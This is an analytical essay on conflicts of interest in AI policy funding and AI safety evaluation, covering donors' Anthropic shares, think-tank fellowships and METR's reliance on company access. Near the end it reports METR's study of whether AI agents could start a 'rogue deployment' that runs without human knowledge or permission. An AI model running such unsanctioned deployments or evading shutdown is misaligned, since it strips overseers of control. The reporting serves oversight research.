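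### Staff on loan to the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and other non-profits lend staff to the government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he used the law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

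The documents show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy was therefore not paying him to work in the White House, which weakens one version of the criticism. Its tie to him was looser, in that it had paid for most of the institute that he and Matheny came from. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that President Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

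The newspaper also reports that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the export controls. Anthropic sent the letter after Buchanan had done his work, so it shows that the company favored the policy, not that the company or its investors were behind it. The newspaper acknowledges that a tie to CSET does not mean the donors were dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. That supports the view that Buchanan was sincere, but the dual-role argument depends on donors selecting people in this way.

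The practice did not start with Coefficient or with people who worry about catastrophe. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office who later became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt was also heavily invested in AI companies.

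### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and their safety tests. That December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that does contract research for the government, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4. Matheny was RAND's chief executive by then, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risks.

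Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Matheny in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of a RAND centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. He listed Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He asked for a full account of RAND's part in the order and the names of any staff whom another organisation paid for their work at RAND.

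Parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but it belongs to neither. It did have a financial connection to OpenAI, to which it committed $30 million in 2017, as the Chronicle reports.

By Cruz's own account, a RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which sounds like a smaller role than the one Politico described. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND exists to do research on critical topics and share it. RAND has also said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

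Governments often ask think tanks for help with drafting, and RAND had made its recommendations in public. If RAND staff wrote some of the order, the match with Alstott's testimony shows that they were persuasive. But the order does not independently confirm RAND's advice, because to some extent it was RAND's own opinion. The dual-role argument seems right on this point.

The role of the $16 million grant is much less clear. To show that it mattered, one would need evidence that without it, RAND's experts would have given different advice or the White House would have listened to somebody else. Neither Cruz's letter nor the accounts of Politico's reporting contain any. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the White House only the year before, which might explain RAND's access just as well.

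These cases make the argument's conclusion plausible but limited. If a Horizon fellow gives a senator a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that relies on research by another Coefficient grantee, the senator has fewer than three independent sources, although probably more than one. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim being made. An experiment on a public model can be repeated by somebody with other funding, but a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is can't be checked that way, so the senator should care more about who chose the people making it.

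### The case for the funder

Anyone can look up Coefficient's goals and most of the groups it funds. Lazzaro's description of its influence as covert doesn't fit well with an institute that publishes its fellows' names and placements. Still, a grant database only helps people who think to check it, and someone reading a bill has no reason to know that a fellow worked on it.

Coefficient would also make no money from an AI licensing law, whereas a company that lobbied against one might save a great deal. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic complicates this, although he has moved the stake to a charity. Even if Coefficient had no profit motive at all, a think tank it funds would still have a source of bias, because it needs its grant renewed.

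Companies spend a lot on influence too. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. The gap is smaller if one includes the institutes, since CSET alone received an average of about $32 million a year from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. These totals don't measure influence on AI law, because the companies lobby on many subjects and most of what an institute does is research. They also don't reflect the difference in position between a lobbyist and a fellow. A senator knows that a Google lobbyist represents Google, but a fellow works on her own staff, and she may ask him to identify errors in what the lobbyist told her.

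Another defence is that every funder has a view. Companies want to sell AI, governments want economic growth and military strength, and even a foundation that gave AI no money would be expressing a view. This is true, but it is mainly a reason to want several funders with different views.

The most persuasive defence of these funders is that much of the work might not exist without their money. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and federal agencies still pay for little alignment research. Companies do more of it, but under their own constraints. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked through papers for unflattering implications. He said it discouraged people from starting some projects. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger,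 made a similar point about governance in an interview reported by TNW. He said that government was not going to move as fast as philanthropy, and that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves".

This is a strong case for funding the research but a weaker one for also funding the policy work, which Coefficient could in principle leave to other donors. Coefficient would probably answer that other donors neglect policy too. In its 2025 announcement, it lists many types of advocacy among the things that are underfunded because their benefits are spread so widely. It also offers to draw up lists of possible grants for other donors in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. This could make a grantee less dependent on a single funder. But the dual-role argument is about who chooses the grantees, and a donor who picks from Coefficient's list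 isn't making a fully independent choice.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Cruz and the critics whom Politico quoted both thought that Open Philanthropy's money helps large AI companies, but they disagreed about how. The critics thought that talk of distant risks would spare the companies from rules about present harms, while Cruz thought that new rules would protect established companies from competition. Both could be right if Congress were strict about future dangers and lax about current ones, but people who allege regulatory capture often want opposite remedies.

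David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and himself a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the claims, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

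Sacks had left the post by August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he still repeated the charge on a podcast he co-hosts, after another investor told a second-hand story about the scale of Amodei's ambitions.

Sacks was attacking a company, and his charge does not apply to a foundation like Coefficient without some further link. The charge also depends on motive, because Anthropic's leaders are not fear-mongering if they believe their own warnings, even if the rules they want would help the company. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, so it is more useful to ask whom a given rule would burden. The reporting duty in Biden's order initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale far beyond most startups, so it would have fallen first on the companies it was supposedly protecting. A rule like that could still slow down a rival that was catching up.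 Anthropic has an interest in how Congress writes such rules, as do the companies that oppose them and the investors who back startups.

In 2025, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It asked about their funding and any links to Musk, saying it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. The groups denied that he was and said the company was trying to intimidate them. A court may have good reason to ask whether one party to a lawsuit is secretly paying the other's critics, but a subpoena is not evidence that this is happening. The dispute was also about a rival's money rather than whether a donor can fund both research and policy work.

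### Whether anyone changed their mind

All of these attacks cite funding, but none shows that Coefficient or its grantees lost credibility with people who had trusted them before. Cruz had other reasons to oppose the executive order. In his letter, he calls it a plan to control speech and complains of "woke" safety standards. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, as his party had promised during the campaign. His administration also rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports. Coefficient's grantees had worked on these policies, but a new president with different views is enough to explain why they were reversed.

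The Politico articles are somewhat better evidence, because several people Politico interviewed called the fellowships a conflict of interest, and not all of them opposed regulation. Even so, a quotation does not show whether the critic used to think otherwise.

There are some signs that Coefficient's network has kept its standing. A Horizon recruitment notice on a Rutgers University jobs site lists past placements at the White House, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and the Department of War. The Pentagon adopted the name Department of War in September 2025, so Horizon was still recruiting after two years of criticism. The notice does not show how many offices turned a fellow down, or which administration the placements date from. Coefficient also directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in the first ten and a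 half months of 2025, although these totals cover all its causes. In 2026 OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood, a Coefficient grantee, investigate OpenAI's agents, even though the company had earlier wanted to know who was paying its critics.

None of this proves that officials or the public trust the funder. There seems to be no poll on this, and demand for help from the funder's grantees is a poor measure of trust. A congressional office that accepts a fellow may have looked into who pays him and decided that it does not matter, or it may simply want an AI expert whose salary does not come out of its budget.

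## Donations that come from AI company shares

A donor who owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to care what outside evaluators conclude about it. If the donor's foundation pays for a test of the company's newest model, a bad result may lower the share price and leave the donor poorer. This conflict is indirect because the money comes from a shareholder rather than the company.

The sums involved grew sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. The shares sold at $83 each, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders and many employees have promised some of their shares to charity, and two of the main donors to AI safety were early investors.

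### From shareholder to evaluator

A shareholder gives shares, or cash from selling them, to a foundation. The foundation makes a grant to an evaluator, often on the advice of a grantmaker such as Coefficient. The evaluator tests a model and publishes a report. Investors who read the report may then sell the company's shares, which lowers the value of any shares the shareholder and the foundation still own.

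Influence could enter at any of these steps, but most likely when the foundation chooses grantees. Foundations turn down many proposals for ordinary reasons, so outsiders can't tell when one rejects an evaluator for being too hard on the company. The evaluator's staff may also soften a report to get the grant renewed. Direct interference with a finding seems less likely, because someone would have to ask for it and the person asked could leak the request.

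It is unclear how much a safety report affects a share price. If investors ignore these reports, a harsh one costs the shareholder nothing. There has been little chance to find out, because Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026 and OpenAI still has none.

### What a critical report could cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A foundation has $10 billion, 40% of it in one AI company, and gives an evaluator $20 million. The evaluator finds a serious flaw in the company's model, and the share price falls by 5%. To get the foundation's loss, multiply its total wealth by the fraction in the company and by the fall in price:

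$10 billion × 0.40 × 0.05 = $200 million

The foundation has paid $20 million for a report that causes it to lose $200 million. If only 2% of its wealth were in the company, it would lose $10 million, half the grant. At 4%, the loss would equal the grant.

The loss is also 2% of the foundation's wealth in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Both foundations could truthfully say they own shares in the company, but the size of the secondary interest, which Thompson asks about, differs greatly between them.

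The example assumes that the report causes the fall and that the fall lasts. Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. On 24 November they traded below $83, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, an Argentine article on one of the investors. A foundation that plans to hold such shares for ten years has little reason to fear a 5% dip.

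It may even want the evaluator to find the flaw, because a real flaw could eventually cause an accident that costs the company far more than 5%, and a long-term owner would rather know in time to fix it. This is a good argument for letting shareholders pay for evaluations, but it is weaker if the shareholder is about to sell. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to 365 days to sell, with some exceptions. An owner waiting for that date might prefer bad news to come out after it.

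A critical report about a rival could instead make the foundation richer. An evaluator that ranks several companies can therefore please a shareholder in one of them by rating that company generously or its rivals harshly.

### When the donor has pledged the money to charity

Suppose the donor in the example has promised the whole $10 billion to charity. The 5% fall would then leave nobody personally poorer, so an accusation of greed would make little sense, but the foundation would have $200 million less to give away. If it thought it could save a life for $5,000 (another invented figure), it would count the loss as 40,000 lives. A trustee who would be ashamed to protect his own fortune at an evaluator's expense might feel a duty to protect the foundation's money.

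When a donor pledges AI company shares to a foundation, the conflict of interest remains, but the secondary interest becomes the foundation's budget instead of the donor's private gain. The conflict still meets Bero and Grundy's tests, because the foundation could sell the shares and holding them gives it a reason to favour one company.

The pledge may make the conflict milder, though. A foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has a strong reason to want accurate evaluations, and it might gladly give up $200 million for a report that helped prevent one. That depends on the trustees still putting this goal ahead of the money, and on the donor keeping his promise, since he can usually change his mind until he hands over the shares.

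### Moskovitz, Tuna and Karnofsky

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple have no stake in OpenAI because their 2017 contribution to it was a grant.

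The size of the Anthropic stake is uncertain. In November 2025, Forbes estimated it at $500 million, about 2% of the couple's combined personal and foundation wealth of roughly $21 billion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says Forbes later reported that the holding could be as much as 0.8% of the company. That would have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026 and roughly $11 billion at the listing price. If the upper figure is right and their other wealth has not changed much, Coefficient's largest donors have about a third of their wealth in one AI company. The couple could be close to either version of the invented example.

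It is also unclear who holds the shares. Moskovitz wrote that they were "entirely in our foundation", but Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that they had not literally gone to Coefficient. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that a spokesperson described the recipient to the New York Times only as a non-profit. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, does not list Anthropic, but it groups private investments without naming the companies. Because of the transfer, the couple do not expect to profit personally. Without the recipient's name, outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any shares or whom it supports.

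In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped to pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. His post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported the claim without checking it. Bass also argued that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, and that this journalism raises Anthropic's value. Since he holds that the shareholder gains from both frightening news and reassuring evaluations, it is hard to think of a finding that would count against his argument.

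Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. The article found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also said that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence, but gave no support for that claim.

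The marriage mattered most while Karnofsky still worked at Open Philanthropy, because a grant to one of Anthropic's critics could have hurt his wife's company and the value of her shares. The conflict is weaker now that he works for Anthropic, because any influence would have to come through former colleagues, who may find it awkward to fund harsh criticism of a friend's employer.

### Tallinn and SaferAI

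Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has warned about AI for years, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million in total and owns 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the listing price, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* says that nobody has disclosed his exact stake. Forbes puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, so around three quarters of it may depend on Anthropic, compared with 40% in the invented example.

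Tallinn says he did not invest for the money. He told Semafor in 2023 that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*). Before he invested, he asked Dario Amodei to look for offers from venture capital firms, so that he could take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI development. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he helped to start a race, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because his wealth rises with Anthropic's value whatever his reasons for buying the shares.

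He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI scores 12 companies on 65 criteria, using a published method. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the method. The newsletter found no conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic has consistently ranked first, but SaferAI has downgraded it three times. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7.

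The downgrades are evidence that Tallinn doesn't control the ratings and that SaferAI isn't afraid of him. They are weaker evidence against a subtler bias in how the companies are ranked, and a shareholder may care more about Anthropic's rank than its score. A company that scores 1.7 can still advertise itself as the safest if its rivals score lower. Anthropic may also deserve to rank first. Somebody with no stake in any of the companies could test this by applying SaferAI's published criteria and seeing whether the order changed.

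Tallinn's other actions suggest that he will support work that could cost him money. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause for six months. Anthropic did not sign, and Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed in it and in other AI companies he had funded. A pause would probably have hurt his investment. But his stake was worth much less then, and it is harder to predict what anyone would do with $15.6 billion at risk.

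### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and KSL values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei presented the pledge as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth enough to break society. Even if all seven keep the pledge, they will have about $28 billion left, or $4 billion each on average, so they have a private as well as a charitable interest in the share price.

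About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

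The Associated Press story describes a third pool of money, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which gets 5% of the company's shares. A Russian report, *Anthropic передаст общественному фонду 5% своих акций* (2026), says that Anthropic will own the fund outright and that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations. If this fund paid an evaluator, the conflict would be direct because the money would come from the company.

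With the board's approval, the fund can receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half from its level at the listing. The next threshold is a share price of about $124.50, at which 2% would be worth around $42 billion. If the price were just below that, even a mildly critical report could delay the transfer to charity.

The pledges name no recipients, so nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research would probably receive money. If 1% of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety, that would be about as much as Coefficient expects to give to the field in 2026. Some people in the field worry that Anthropic's donors will favour technical research that helps the company over groups that want to slow it down. This could happen without any coordination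 if thousands of employees who share an outlook each give to groups they admire.

One critic of the pledges has proposed a test of whether the donations are biased. If they are, funding for organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly over the next five years than funding for the rest of the field. Slower growth would not prove bias, because it could have other causes, but measuring it is better than guessing at donors' motives.

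Even if the shares cause no bias, they make funding less reliable. TNW points out that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the case for checking them gets stronger. The field has already lost a donor whose wealth depended on one company. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

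### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example of a donor with nearly all its wealth in one AI company. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at a valuation from earlier in 2026, and it appoints the company's board. An evaluator that used the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would depend on the company's controlling shareholder, which is very close to depending on the company. If the evaluator tested models from Anthropic, a competitor, the foundation might gain from a harsh verdict.

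Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the OpenAI Foundation can defend its role by pointing to its stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity and to its power to make OpenAI respond to an unfavorable report. An outside donor can only publish the report. But the people who run the foundation would have to decide whether a warning justified a loss of billions of dollars, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had decided well.

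The table applies the 5% fall from the invented example to the real holdings. Anthropic's shares are valued at the listing price, and all the figures are rough.

| Holder | Value of shares | Loss from a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $11B |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $140B | $7B, of which they have pledged $5.6B to charity |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $71B | $3.5B |
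| Jaan Tallinn | $15.6B | $780M |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit vehicle | up to $11B | up to $550M |

The founders' loss would be nearly four times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. For holders this large, the cost of an evaluation is tiny compared with how much its findings could change their wealth.

### Bak-Coleman's critique

Nine days after the listing, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. It responded to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. The letter set out conditions for embedded evaluators and asked AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman, who also led the studies of industry ties in social media research, doubts that many of the forum's members meet this standard.

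Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, donors and the forum's members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, CSET (the Georgetown institute that Coefficient funded) and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman accepts that there are exceptions and that his map is incomplete, and he asks readers to report errors because he used AI extensively to make it.

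He then uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would not think that passing the money through a charity made the evaluator independent.

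Defenders of this funding can reply that groups that receive it do publish critical findings. SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic are a good example. METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents is a weaker one, because Moskovitz and Tuna own no OpenAI shares, and an investor in Anthropic might even have gained from it. Critical reports also cannot show which evaluators never got a grant. They do show that a shareholder's money does not always prevent criticism of the company, and Bak-Coleman's essay does not discuss them.

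Another reply is that the field has many donors. Several governments also pay for evaluations, and METR turns down donations from AI company employees. But the funders are less varied than their number suggests, since Moskovitz and Tallinn give through some of the same funds and have the same financial interest through their Anthropic shares. A mix of donors tied to Anthropic and to OpenAI would help more because their interests conflict, though each group could still bias the studies it funds, as rival drug companies seem to.

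Bak-Coleman expected a third reply, that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that his point is about the structure and how the public sees it, which individual actions do not change. He is right about donated shares, since the charity still loses money if the price falls, but he seems wrong about sold ones. A former OpenAI employee who has sold all her shares may still have friends and habits of thought from the company, but she no longer has a financial conflict. A reasonable outsider who knew the facts would trust her more than a colleague who still had $10 million in OpenAI stock.

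The comparison with oil also fits some donors better than others. "Carboniferous Giving" suggests a charity whose money comes from the industry its grantees judge. That fits the OpenAI Foundation and may soon fit much of the field, but most of Moskovitz and Tuna's money came from Facebook. Bak-Coleman also dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, so he disagrees with many of these groups about more than their funding. That disagreement is no reason to reject his map. His critique is most persuasive where a donor with a large stake in a company pays for an evaluation of that company.

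### Whether safety researchers should hold shares

The same question arises inside Anthropic, where much of a researcher's pay comes as shares. Staff and outside critics debated it publicly after a new recruit, whose job involved the character and values of Anthropic's AI model Claude, said he would accept his shares. One critic thought this was a basic mistake. He argued that people whose evaluations might show that further training was unsafe should make sure they would not lose a huge sum by saying so.

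The recruit agreed that the conflict was real, and that it was worse for the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and give them up later if his role or the situation changed. He wanted to be able to donate a lot of money, but he also said he valued security, freedom and helping his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could leave, or see the shares lose their value, without hardship.

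Another employee thought his shares hardly affected his judgement. He had promised half of them to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. When he argued internally for something that would cost Anthropic money, he did not notice himself thinking about the shares' value. He thought his friends, colleagues and stable, prestigious job biased him much more. A critic replied, much as Thompson would, that people do not notice everything that influences them.

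The employee's better argument also applies to foundations. His colleagues owned far more shares than he did and wanted to support similar causes, so giving up his own would leave him with nearly all of his charitable reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed. Refusing shares removes a private interest but does little to weaken the hope that the company's wealth will fund good causes.

People also disagreed about whether a researcher would be more credible with or without shares. A shareholder who warns colleagues that a model is dangerous is arguing against his own financial interest, and they may find that persuasive because they would lose money too. Outsiders often cannot tell which statements help the company, and many suspect that even talk of extinction is good for business. A researcher with no shares would probably be more credible to outsiders.

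Safety researchers who refused shares would take a large pay cut, while colleagues who make the models more powerful would not. Some good researchers might then choose to work on making models more powerful instead. Anthropic could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash, which the public share price now makes easier to calculate. This looks like the best option for people whose findings influence whether Anthropic releases a model. They would still depend on Anthropic for their salaries, and the leaders who hear their warnings would still own billions of dollars in shares.

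## How evaluators depend on the companies they test

An evaluator that avoided every donor with AI shares could still depend on the company whose model it tests, whether for payment, access or employment. The access it needs may include permission to see a model before release, free computing to run it, and confidential records to interpret the results. Its staff may have worked for the company or hope to work there.

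Evaluators can depend on a company for payment, access or employment, and removing one dependence leaves the others. A university researcher who tests a public chatbot at her own expense needs neither payment nor access from the company, but she may want a job there next year. An inspector with a legal right to enter the company's offices would not need its permission, but he might have worked there for ten years. METR has removed nearly all of its dependence on payment, so it is a good case for studying how much access and employment matter.

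### METR's money

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that she would be more effective outside the company, where she had been one of the most openly critical employees. METR now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

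METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly directs Tallinn's giving, so it is somewhat exposed to the indirect conflict of having donors who hold Anthropic shares. Protos reported that a viral post by Kevin Bass described Coefficient as one of METR's backers. METR's list of donors does not name Coefficient, but the list is incomplete.

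METR's rule against donations from employees of frontier AI companies used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule is expensive now that Anthropic's staff have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity. As worded on METR's website, the rule covers donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, but it does not obviously cover donations from former employees who still own shares.

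METR has enough money to be strict, and does not need a fee from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to CNBC (2026), it announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per person, although donors may pay over several years.

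### Free computing and permission

METR uses a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. Organizations disagree about whether this counts as payment. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists credits for using its models as one form of compensation for assessors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another non-profit, also treats credits differently from payment. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

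The free tokens that METR spends on testing a company's own model are a cost of the test, and METR gains little else from them. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and these are a gift in kind because they save it money. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy those tokens and remove the financial tie.

An evaluator cannot buy access to an unreleased model, because nobody sells it. Only the developer can provide early versions, training records or the logs of its monitoring systems. Evaluators can test a model without permission if anyone can download it. According to its list of past assessments, METR tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in early 2025, with no company involvement. Its assessments of new OpenAI and Anthropic models that spring were partnerships with the companies.

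METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with non-public models and its free computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). She did not name the evaluators or say what they had left out, so METR's disclosure is the better evidence.

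A company can also limit what an evaluator finds by giving it too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. An evaluator often needs at least 20, according to the industry standard that SecureBio uses. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only two days on OpenAI's premises at first, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI later invited the team back twice. The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A company could set such short deadlines because it was in a hurry to release a model, even if it didn't fear the results.

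### What METR admits it left out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how access affects an evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

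The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They did have other powers, and METR lists them:

- Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
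- The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR made small changes in response to their comments.

METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced the silent exit option and its own smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

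The silent exit seems the most serious of these. Nothing indicates that a company used it, but readers would not know if one had. A company whose monitoring had done very badly would have had the most reason to leave. The report would then have covered only the better companies, and its reassuring finding that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment robust would have been less reliable for the industry as a whole.

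The dropped claims are harder to assess, because a careful writer leaves out any claim she cannot defend, whoever it is about. It would be a problem if METR cut weak criticisms but kept equally weak praise. METR does not say that this happened, but it mentions the dropped claims as an example of how its relationships affected its work, so those relationships presumably made it a little more cautious about criticism. Even so, it told four companies that their agents might be able to run without permission, and it says it stands by its conclusions.

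METR's other major publication that month was a much more critical review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

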